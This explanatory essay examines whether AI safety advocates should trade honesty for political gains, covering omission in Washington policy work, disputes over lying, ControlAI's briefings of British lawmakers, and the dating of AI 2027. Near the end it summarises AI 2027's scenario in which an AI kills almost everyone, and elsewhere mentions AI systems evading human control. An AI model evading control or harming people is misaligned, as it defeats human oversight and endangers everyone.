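# When AI safety advocacy trades honesty and clear thinking for lower risk

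## What the tradeoff is and who bears the costs

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Occasionally they could do something that might lower that risk but would mislead someone, cloud their own judgment or make others trust them less.

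Suppose a state legislature is one vote short of passing a law that would make AI companies test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities. In one district, most voters believe a new data center has drained the town's wells. An advocate for the law has read the water utility's records and knows this is false. The district's representative will probably vote yes if she repeats the claim at a public meeting and no if she corrects it.

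The case for repeating the false claim about wells has some merit. If the law lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, and the harm is one mistaken belief. The advocate can return to strict honesty once the law has passed. She would also be drawing on anger that already exists. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a lower net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article lists job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the public's main worries. An advocate can speak truthfully about all of these, but she faces a difficulty when her audience's most common worry is false.

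Community epistemics means how well a group forms true beliefs, including whether its members say what they think, check claims and change their minds. EA Forum's *Community epistemic health*, a page that collects discussions of the subject, similarly describes it as how well the EA movement uses evidence and reason, and which norms shape how its members talk and form beliefs. An epistemic cost is damage an action does to the accuracy of beliefs held by the public, the community or the person acting. A reputational cost is a loss of standing or trust with some audience.

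Losing honesty and losing standing are separate harms, though a liar who gets caught suffers both. An honest warning can also damage someone's standing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worked on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Those researchers lost standing for saying what they believed, whereas the advocate in the town hall will become more popular if she repeats the story about the wells.

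### Reputation and PR

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, distinguished guarding a reputation from managing PR in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021). In her account, a person who guards a reputation, or "honor", has fixed standards and wants others to know that she keeps them. Her example is the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who pay their debts and make sure everyone knows it. A person who manages PR has no such standards and instead guesses which words will upset people, especially journalists, and tries to speak without provoking them. Salamon predicted that thinking in terms of PR would lead people into harmful and confused actions, and she suspected that it discourages them from saying anything at all.

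The post drew 95 comments on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community argues. Duncan Sabien thought that someone doing PR succeeds only if people think well of him, so he depends on the least reasonable member of the audience, while someone trying to be honorable only has to follow good methods. Another commenter objected that honor works only with people who care about it and judge fairly, and that PR exists because some listeners are hostile. A third expected organizations to drift toward PR whatever anyone advised, because they can use a poll to find out what audiences like but have no comparable way to find out what is honorable.

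Rob Bensinger, also in the comments, separated three aims: having particular virtues, convincing others that one has them, and winning others' approval. His distinction fits the town hall better than Salamon's pair does. The advocate who repeats the claim wins approval but gives up honesty, and she keeps her reputation for honesty only as long as nobody else reads the utility's records. The researchers whom academics called fringe stayed honest but lost approval.

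### Four ways the harm is done

The most obvious harm is that the public comes to believe something false. The town blames the data center for the trouble with its wells and stops looking for the real cause. The belief can also persist after the vote and lead people to support the wrong policy. Raymond Arnold, who works on the team that runs LessWrong, fears this outcome. He wrote in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025) that he did not want to follow the path of environmentalists who ban nuclear power and make things worse.

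Advocates can also come to believe their own simplifications. A campaigner who tells fifty audiences that disaster will come by 2030 may forget that 2030 was his pessimistic case. The writer Julia Galef offers an explanation in her book on motivated reasoning, the habit of reasoning toward the conclusion one wants. *The Scout Mindset*, Matuschak's notes on the book, lists the six needs she says such reasoning serves: comfort, self-esteem, morale, persuasion, image and belonging. Persuasion here means convincing ourselves so that we can convince others, which comes close to describing an advocate's job.

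Thinking about AI risk may be especially prone to bias. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), by a former researcher on a US intelligence program about bias in analysts, points out that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the kind at issue, so events do little to correct a campaigner whose estimate has drifted. The essay also argues that measured effects understate the problem, because confirmation bias acts at several stages of thinking and compounds over a long argument. That seems plausible, but it is an inference from laboratory findings, not a measurement of how far any advocate's beliefs have moved.

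People may also keep quiet about their doubts. A researcher who thinks the testing law is badly drafted may say nothing because her friends have publicly backed it. Arnold says one source of this silence is a "mutual reputation alliance", an unspoken agreement to praise one another and withhold criticism. He adds that people hold back bad information about the powerful out of fear as well as loyalty, and that those who rally support or dig up private information will probably put some pressure on everyone around them not to question the story.

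Some members of this community reportedly hold back their views. Luke Kemp and a co-author published a critique of the methods used to study existential risk. In the post announcing it, *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, the co-author reported that some people had reached the same arguments independently but asked the pair not to attach their names to them. This account comes from two critics and covers only people who chose to talk to them. It is decent evidence that some members were afraid to speak, but weak evidence of how many were or whether anyone would have punished them.

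Careful people may also leave, or never join. A statistician might question a figure on a slide at a meeting, be treated as an opponent, and not come back. *A quickly written model of epistemic health in EA groups* describes how a group becomes like this without anyone intending it. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reason how to do the most good, and that has put much of its money and talent into AI safety.) People's conclusions are much easier to see than the quality of their reasoning, so groups end up admitting people for their conclusions. The next leaders come from those members and admit people the same way. The author presents this loop as an intuition, without data. If it is right, the loss is hard to notice from inside, because the people who would have noticed it have left or never joined.

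In each of these cases, the person who chooses the act bears only part of the harm. The advocate gets her vote, but people in the town still believe something false. If they find out the story was false, they will also distrust other people who lobby for AI safety in that state, none of whom lied.

### From simplification to lying

These acts range from harmless to plainly dishonest. Suppose an advocate thinks there is roughly a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone this century, but she isn't confident in that number. If she tells a crowd, "I think there's a real chance this kills us all, and I might be wrong," she is simplifying honestly, because the crowd ends up with roughly the belief it would have had from a fuller explanation. If she talks to a senator only about AI-assisted fraud and lets him assume that's why she came, she is misleading him by omission, which means leaving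 a false impression by withholding something relevant. She would be exaggerating if she said AI will certainly kill everyone, and lying if she cited a survey of scientists that nobody ran.

LessWrong's *Honesty* page defines honesty as telling the truth and not being deceptive. The omission to the senator meets the first part of that definition but may not meet the second, which is why people who agree that lying is wrong still disagree about silence. Proposals for firm honesty rules draw the line at different points in the order.

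The order reflects how directly the speaker creates a false belief, not how much harm results. Silence in front of a minister who is about to write a law could do more harm than an outright lie at a dinner party. The line between honest simplification and deception also isn't sharp. A reasonable test is whether the listener, on hearing the rest, would feel that the speaker had given her the short version or tricked her.

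### Why this community worries about it

Most political movements shade the truth at times without debating it at length. AI safety advocates are unusual because many of them came to AI risk through a culture that was first interested in clear thinking. One of that culture's founding essays is *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was also among the first to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He claimed that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they know their side, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, and doing otherwise feels like treachery. He attributed this to evolution, saying that losing a political argument could mean death for our ancestors. He calls that explanation obvious and offers no evidence for it, but the behavior he describes is familiar even if the explanation is wrong.

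In his essay, Yudkowsky called politics an important domain for applying rationality but a terrible one for learning it, and he asked writers to stop taking needless swipes at a party when their subject was something else. Readers often take this as advice to stay out of politics, though he wrote that he was not saying people should be apolitical. *Politics is the mind-killer, but maybe we should talk about it anyway* (2024) adds that abstaining may stop being possible once a group has enough influence, because others see it as a threat, criticize it in bad faith or try to capture its institutions. Those moves are very hard to tell from honest criticism and participation.

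Galef describes the same worry in gentler terms. In an interview quoted in A Learning Day's *Scout Mindset* (2021), she defines scout mindset as the motivation to see things as they are, and soldier mindset as the motivation to defend one's beliefs against threatening evidence. The EA Forum entry on scout mindset adds that scouts treat being wrong as a chance to revise their beliefs, while soldiers treat it as a humiliating defeat. Campaigning rewards soldier mindset, at least in the short run. The town hall advocate has to persuade the room tonight and still be able to notice next month that her law is bad.

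The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a concrete example of this worry. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism and AI safety. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay, and it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The customers were the main victims, but the fraud also hurt the reputations of people who had taken his grants or merely called themselves effective altruists, though they had no part in it.

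The money had done some damage before the collapse. Arnold recalls that there was so much funding in those years that the community had begun to attract grifters, and that he heard people say outright that they could get paid just for professing concern for the right causes. How far Bankman-Fried's moral views led to his crimes remains in dispute. A multibillion-dollar fraud is poor evidence about what follows from one exaggerated speech, but it is better evidence that one person's dishonesty can harm everyone associated with him.

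### The same conflict in climate science

Climate scientists had this argument decades earlier. Stephen Schneider told *Discover* in 1989 that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but that as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster. He said that reducing the risk requires public support, which requires media coverage, so "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

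Critics tended to leave that sentence out. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, that Schneider had said scientists should consider "stretching the truth", a phrase Schneider never used. Schneider replied in the same paper that he had been complaining about soundbites and had campaigned against the idea that ends justify means. He had also proposed two remedies: finding metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publishing at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice of values.

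The full quotation clears Schneider of recommending lies, but it may not clear him of recommending omission, since making little mention of one's doubts is a form of omission. His closing hope gives no method for avoiding this, though the two remedies do, up to a point. The metaphor is better than the book because it reaches people who hear only a soundbite, most of whom will never open the book. Schneider's candor about the dilemma also hurt him, and opponents were still using the shortened quotation against him seven years later.

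### Four questions to ask of any case

The act in the town hall misleads the voters and probably their representative, and after enough meetings it may mislead the advocate as well.

The claim lowers the risk only if it sways the vote, the law passes, the law makes companies test, the tests catch something the companies would otherwise have missed, and the companies act on it. If any of these steps is unlikely, the estimate of 800,000 lives falls sharply.

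A reporter might publish the utility's records. The representative, who repeated the claim on her word, would then stop taking her calls, and perhaps calls from anyone who talks about AI risk.

She could retract the claim, but the retraction may not reach everyone who heard it, and the law would still rest on a vote she won with it. Arnold thinks many of these problems are tolerable in a single political maneuver, after which people return to other work and the consequences stay limited. The problems grow for a group that plans to keep acting for years, as most AI safety organizations do.

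## Keeping quiet about extinction in order to be heard in government

Some people who worked on AI policy in Washington in 2023 had gone there because they feared human extinction, but in meetings with officials they talked mainly about other dangers. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is an inside account, a published conversation between Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, a policy worker who had moved to Washington. Jimenez said she was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then turn to the true concerns most relevant to the policy she was recommending. These were usually foreign adversaries and terrorists misusing AI, or systems that could soon help people make bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks.

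Some also kept quiet about whom they knew. Habryka had heard from several effective altruists in Washington that recruiters for important policy jobs asked recruits to play down their personal ties, and punished those who talked about them openly. Jimenez had met a milder version elsewhere. A few people in AI governance told her they would play down the friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other, and they wanted her to do the same. It saddened her that being honest would then look like betrayal. Neither speaker gave numbers, and much of what they described was secondhand, so the conversation is good evidence that the practice existed, but we can't infer much from it about how common it was.

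### The case for leaving it out

A visitor might have fifteen minutes to persuade a senator's aide that the technology behind today's chatbots could lead to human extinction. She would have to explain why companies would build machines smarter than people, why those machines might pursue goals nobody intended, and why nobody could simply switch them off. The claim that AI may soon help a terrorist grow a pathogen needs much less explanation and supports the same request, a law that makes companies test their models. She can make that argument and leave out extinction without telling the aide anything false.

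Jimenez had heard of at least one congressional office that took a visitor less seriously after the visitor brought up extinction. Other staffers told her the subject would go over badly, but cited no particular case. She also thought the press was unfair to people with links to effective altruism, because journalists who mentioned those links usually brought up the FTX fraud and left out the years the community had spent thinking about catastrophic risk.

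Besides fearing ridicule, advocates may stay quiet because a government that comes to believe AI could overpower humanity may decide to build it first. Jimenez leaned toward approving of people who asked colleagues to stay quiet for that reason, but she disliked the same request when it came from a fear of prejudicing the media against the issue.

These habits predated the Washington jobs. Transformer describes AI safety as a field that deliberately excluded the public for years and held most discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly.

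### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published in October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour called this practice lying. They ran Conjecture, an AI company in London, and had been lobbying for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They kept meeting people who privately wanted a halt too but considered it infeasible. Those people thought an extreme demand would make them less credible when they made smaller requests, so they chose their words tactically, while avoiding outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief is lying whenever it predictably leaves others believing something false, whatever the speaker intends.

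Leahy and Alfour also argued that the tactic defeats its own purpose, because each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak. They said listeners often told them that their position was a minority one even within AI safety, because better-known people had publicly endorsed milder measures. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to hold back a model until its safeguards match its dangers. Supporters presented these policies as a moderate alternative to a halt, which made the halt look extreme. On this view, people who complain about a narrow Overton window, the range of positions one can voice in politics without being dismissed, are themselves keeping it narrow.

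The pair conceded that honest people would suffer personally in the short term. They said people should be honest even if it seemed to raise the chance of disaster, partly because political maneuvering has more unintended consequences than the person doing it expects. Their argument combines a moral rule with a forecast, and someone can reject the rule while accepting the forecast.

Alfour then explained his definition in *On Lies and Liars* (2023). He counts as a lie anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, including omission and misdirection. He allows exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, or to strangers who pry into one's private life, but he wants much higher standards for talk about extinction. He admits that a person can lie by accident under this definition. That weakens the accusation,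 because the word "liar" normally carries blame by implying intent, and Alfour still assigns the blame without requiring intent.

Several replies questioned whether the accused held the belief Leahy and Alfour ascribed to them. Paul Christiano, the researcher whose silence they had called the loudest, answered that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that slower, better coordinated development would be safer, and usually added that it would be costly and politically hard. In rough numbers, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the chance of catastrophe at 35 percent but thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5 percent. If Greenblatt tells an official that he supports such policies, he is saying what he thinks. Another commenter was glad for people to say that AI could be catastrophic but didn't think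 a general pause was good policy. He compared the situation to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to present environmentalism or an end to economic growth as the solution had substantially hurt the cause.

These replies answer the accusation about a halt better than the accusation about extinction. A person who doubts that a pause would work has no duty to recommend one. But she may still think there is a serious chance that everyone dies, and an official she tells only about bioweapons will not learn that. He may then vote for a law that requires testing whether AI systems help with pathogens, but requires nothing that would detect a system evading human control. Her omission has then changed the law, and the claim that the short version supports the same policy is false.

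Eli Tyre, who had talked with a number of policy people while evaluating grants, defined lying more narrowly in the comments. He believed many of them said true things and left out others that sounded too strange. He would say they were lying only if someone asked them directly about an AI takeover and they implied a lower risk than they privately believed. He guessed that many would do that, but acknowledged he had no specific evidence.

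### Motive, tone and affiliation

Habryka and Jimenez thought the essay raised a real problem in the wrong way. They disliked its language of lying and cowardice and distrusted its source. Habryka recalled that Conjecture had itself pressed LessWrong to delete criticism of OpenAI. Their conversation is more useful than the essay because they distinguish complaints that the essay treats as one.

Jimenez objected that advocates who dwell on lesser dangers mislead people about what they think matters and why, though she did not assume bad intentions. Habryka was more forgiving than one might expect. He had often tried to explain his own work to contractors and donors, only for them to mistake it for something familiar, and he sympathized with anyone who decided that a full explanation wasn't worth the trouble.

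Her complaint about tone applies even to people who mention extinction. Policy staff, she said, tend to speak of AI's immense potential and immense risks and of balancing innovation with safety. They may mean every word, but "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die." An official who hears "catastrophic risk" in that tone may put the phrase in a press release without believing that the chance is as high as one in ten. Jimenez considered opening meetings by saying how frightened she was, though she noted that a grave tone sometimes gets people laughed out of the room.

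Habryka objected most to concealed affiliation. An official who hears only about bioweapons can still judge that argument, but if he doesn't know that three people advising him belong to the same social circle, he may treat their agreement as independent confirmation. ControlAI, a campaign group that opposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, had a similar problem. People close to Leahy and Alfour ran the campaign, but a commenter on the pair's essay about public honesty pointed out that ControlAI's website named nobody. The site was then updated to identify its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture.

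A Senate hearing that year shows how hard these lines are to apply. Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might arrive. Two played down the possibility. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the government, began his answer with "I don't know." Given Matheny's background, Habryka thought this misrepresented what he believed. Arthur Conmy watched the recording and objected that Peters had ended on a question about timing, which Matheny had answered. After others pointed out that the previous witnesses had taken the question to be about apocalypse, Conmy mostly agreed that Matheny seemed to have avoided the subject on purpose. All of them were guessing at Matheny's private estimate, and "I don't know" may have been accurate.

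### Where the two speakers draw the line

Jimenez objected to people who say there is "some chance" of catastrophe while privately thinking it overwhelmingly likely, and equally to people who exaggerate. She leaned toward accepting silence about extinction in meetings where explaining it would take too long. Her compromise on affiliations was to answer honestly if asked and never ask others to play down their ties, but to feel free not to bring them up.

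Habryka thought hiding affiliations required a stronger justification. He would help friends keep secrets from an authoritarian regime, or from people hostile to someone for being gay, because they would respond in a plainly unreasonable way if they found out. He didn't think people were justified in hiding ties to effective altruism just because they had considered the public's worries about it and found them mistaken. After FTX, he said, the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom.

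He feared that officials might discover for themselves that an intense group with a shared ideology had gained a great deal of power in government. With no way to tell who belonged to it, they might turn on everyone who could be a member, which he compared to McCarthyism. He also thought the danger would be hard to see coming, since the people who know about concealment have reason to cover up the problems it causes.

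Politico had begun covering the subject shortly before they spoke. In October 2023, its reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded by the large effective altruist donor Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December, Politico reported that RAND, which had also taken Open Philanthropy money, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI.

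Habryka and Jimenez were both glad the earlier stories had come out. Jimenez wished people had disclosed the connections themselves, and she thought the coverage had so far done little to obstruct policy work. That counts against the fear that exposure would be ruinous, and against the secrecy meant to prevent it. But she was speaking only weeks after publication, and the stories dealt more with money and jobs than with the requests for silence that Habryka considered most damaging. Hostility grew later. In 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, publicly attacked effective altruists as a well-funded movement behind AI regulation. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but his party's platform had opposed it on ordinary partisan grounds, objecting that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

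Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, offered a more general explanation for such hostility. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favors people who share its concerns for jobs and grants. Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they look at who gains power and resist. Ngo didn't think advocates should always avoid this resistance, and warned that attempts to escape bad publicity often do more harm than the publicity itself. He recommended work that people recognize as legitimate, such as informing the public, and urged advocates to stop seeing it as their job to ensure that things go well, because that idea pushes them toward controlling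 other people.

A later reviewer of Ngo's post agreed with its facts but gave it a score of zero. The reviewer argued that once American voters care about an issue, the parties split over it, and that cooperative behavior by AI safety advocates can't prevent this without electoral reform. If so, Ngo underestimated a drawback of speaking publicly about extinction, which is that it makes the subject prominent enough to polarize the parties as well as to pass laws. This argument applies only to the United States, and it favors quiet work only while the public isn't paying attention. It doesn't justify hiding affiliations, which would give a hostile party more to expose.

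### What happened when people spoke openly

Two public appeals in 2023 broke with the cautious approach. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to a commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, one of the most senior people in AI governance warned shortly before the March letter was published that the letter was stupid and would make later policy work much harder.

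No company paused, but Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the May sentence in her annual address that September. In November, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The senior figure's warning looks wrong, at least for that year. It is less clear that the letters caused the change, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and officials could try both.

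Habryka gave two accounts. In one, cautious governance people had held everyone back, and advocates could have spoken out at least a year earlier, perhaps even in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already voicing concern. In the other, anyone who raised extinction before ChatGPT would have been laughed at. Jimenez doubted that speaking out earlier would have avoided the backlash people feared. The events of 2023 don't settle whether advocates could have spoken out sooner, because the letters and the new AI systems came out at about the same time.

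ControlAI has since provided a more direct test. It began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, and it raises extinction from the start. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2026) wrote that two staff members usually meet a lawmaker, explain the danger from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and ask for a signature on a public statement. Of her 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with lawmakers in person and the rest with their staff. About 42 percent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords and 22 percent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

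When she and her colleagues first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they were told that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026. It also reports more than 160 meetings and a signing rate of about 48.5 percent among politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before they were briefed.

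That rate leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before one began. Half of 160 is 80, so some 45 signatures probably came by other routes, such as emails from constituents or introductions from colleagues. It also excludes lawmakers who ignored the invitation, and those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are presumably more open to the subject than those who don't. It is therefore fair to say that half of the lawmakers who agree to listen will sign, but not that half of all lawmakers can be persuaded. The co-authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was partly founded by its staff, a conflict of interest they disclosed.

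They compared the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won 246 parliamentary supporters in about five and a half years, a much slower rate than ControlAI's. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI's total included roughly 46 MPs, about 7 percent of the House of Commons. The co-authors argue that the referendum campaign had a sympathetic press and majority support in polls before it started, whereas hardly anyone in Parliament had heard of superintelligence. They measured ControlAI's progress over sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began asking for signatures in September 2024. Counting from then would make the campaign look somewhat slower.

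Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. They themselves say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation. ControlAI's aim is to prohibit superintelligence, and García Martínez says her team argued for prohibition more directly as lawmakers came to understand the issue. So even this campaign starts by asking for less than it wants. Unlike in the Washington practice, though, lawmakers hear the real reason for the request at the first meeting.

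Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, treated the results as vindication in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). He argued that persuasion is the easiest part, because lawmakers care about staying alive once someone tells them of the danger. The hard parts, in his view, are getting their attention, informing them and giving them something to do. The "spectre" is his name for the habit, which he sees throughout AI safety, of inventing sophisticated alternatives to telling people plainly about the danger. He had 112 supporters in February and expected the number to snowball.

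One commenter counted only 35 MPs among those 112 and found the number unimpressive. For comparison, 33 MPs had just signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots to children. The commenter looked up five randomly chosen signatories and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. The search turned up nothing for the others, or only remarks on deepfakes and data centers. Alfour answered that he wanted to show that experts were wrong to call extinction unmentionable, not to report on ControlAI's effectiveness. He is right on that narrow point, but he had also accused people at other organizations of avoiding the subject to protect their status and friendships. The commenter was right that this accusation requires evidence that his approach works better than theirs.

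The number of signatures has not snowballed. Thirteen lawmakers joined between February and early May, about half the earlier monthly pace, and Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July. ControlAI had by then turned to legislation, which may explain the slowdown. Its campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but as of the May assessment, the House of Commons had not considered it.

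These results refute the prediction that lawmakers won't attach their names to the word "extinction". They can't show whether a quieter approach would have achieved more, because nobody briefed a comparable group of lawmakers on bioweapons alone. García Martínez credits some of the change to outside events, including a surge in sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI. The British results also may not carry over to the United States. Andrea Miotti (2026) reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that 279 lawmakers were briefed across several countries, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, but the share who went on to give public support is available only for Britain. Still, the evidence that candor fails was never strong, since Jimenez could cite only a secondhand account of one office. García Martínez concluded that a handful of discouraging reactions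 shouldn't change a message one cares about.

ControlAI claims to be candid, but it has itself been accused of misleading the public. Before the briefings it ran a campaign against deepfakes, which Alfour says was one of several short projects that helped get funding started. Habryka accused ControlAI of overstating the harm with selected statistics, and guessed that the campaign's real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its arguments about fraud and nonconsensual pornography. If Habryka's guess is correct, ControlAI hid its real motive from the public, as Leahy and Alfour had accused others of doing with officials.

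### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of AI safety have long had a different objection to talking about extinction, that it distracts people from harms already under way, such as biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about what worried them.

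The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms, and in every case the immediate harms worried them considerably more. An advocate who mentions extinction to the public therefore has little reason to fear displacing other people's causes. The finding is less helpful in a legislature, because a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for discrimination. Jimenez had the opposite worry, that a broad public debate would become so crowded that nobody dealt with extinction. People's greater concern about immediate harms gives that worry some support.

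### Speaking with courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that listeners will treat extinction as embarrassing if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if she speaks of it as an obvious and serious problem. On this account, some of the bad meetings that policy staff remember went badly because of how the staff raised the subject. Soares pointed to his own conversations with officials and to former national security officials' endorsements of a forthcoming book in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky stated their fears without softening them.

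The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is selective because people who dislike a book don't endorse it. Months after publication, a commenter on Alfour's essay wrote that many important people seemed to have read the book, and that they would have expected a visible change in policy if it had persuaded a large share of those readers.

Soares's advice also suits some speakers better than others. He believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so he can sound certain without misrepresenting himself. An advocate who puts the risk at one in ten would mislead people if she copied his manner too closely. García Martínez recommends that advocates tell lawmakers how sure they are of each claim and admit when a question is outside their expertise, because everyone in Parliament sounds confident and few people believe them. An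 advocate can follow both pieces of advice by giving a senator her real estimate, including her doubts, without apologizing for it.

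## The titles of AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

An advocate talking to a senator can explain her doubts about her estimate of the danger, but a title has room only for the estimate. Two of the most widely read works on AI risk came out in 2025 under titles that leave the doubts out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April, describes how AI might surpass people in 2027. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first title named a year earlier than its authors' own middle estimates. The second states what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so it is harder to fault, but it raises a different problem.

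*AI 2027* came from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. In its story, AI systems at a fictional company called OpenBrain take over nearly all coding by early 2027. They then speed up AI research and far exceed people at every mental task by around the end of the year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people barely keep control.

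### The most likely year and the middle year

A forecast of when something will happen assigns a probability to each year. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance that it has happened reaches 50 percent.

Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 11 percent in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median is 2030, the year the running total passes 50 percent. She can truthfully call 2027 her most likely year while thinking there is an 85 percent chance it won't happen then. AI forecasts often have this shape, because a forecaster who expects AI soon usually allows that it could also take decades.

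In the first footnote on AI 2027's front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they disagreed somewhat among themselves, that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer" than the story's, and that the story "depicts something like our mode." The footnote gave no years, but nine months later AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reported that, when AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

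Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, was more open about this in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*. He subtitled it "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw a roughly 80% chance that events would move more slowly. Lifland later described his own view at the time in nearly the same terms.

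AI 2027 disclosed the gap, but a reader had to open a footnote and know what a mode is to find it. She probably wouldn't mind learning later about Kokotajlo's 2028 estimate, but she might feel tricked if she learned that another main author put even odds on 2031.

### Why the authors kept 2027

When the team began drafting in January 2024, 2027 was both Kokotajlo's median and his mode. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, partly because of modeling that Lifland was doing for the project. By then the team had a full draft and was revising it in response to comments. Alexander gave two reasons for keeping the story's dates: Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, and it "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo similarly said that moving everything back a year would have taken a lot of time without changing the story's implications.

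The team chose the name "AI 2027" by survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", which echoed a 2021 blog post where he had forecast AI up to 2026 with unusual success. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In retrospect, he thought only the third would have been better, and even its proposed web address included 2027. Oliver Habryka, whose organization built the website, objected that this title would have described the work badly, because only about seven paragraphs deal with what superintelligence is like and almost all the rest is about how and when it arrives.

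These reasons are ordinary and don't suggest that anyone meant to frighten people with a false date. But while rewriting was inconvenient for the authors, any confusion would affect readers and other people who warn about AI.

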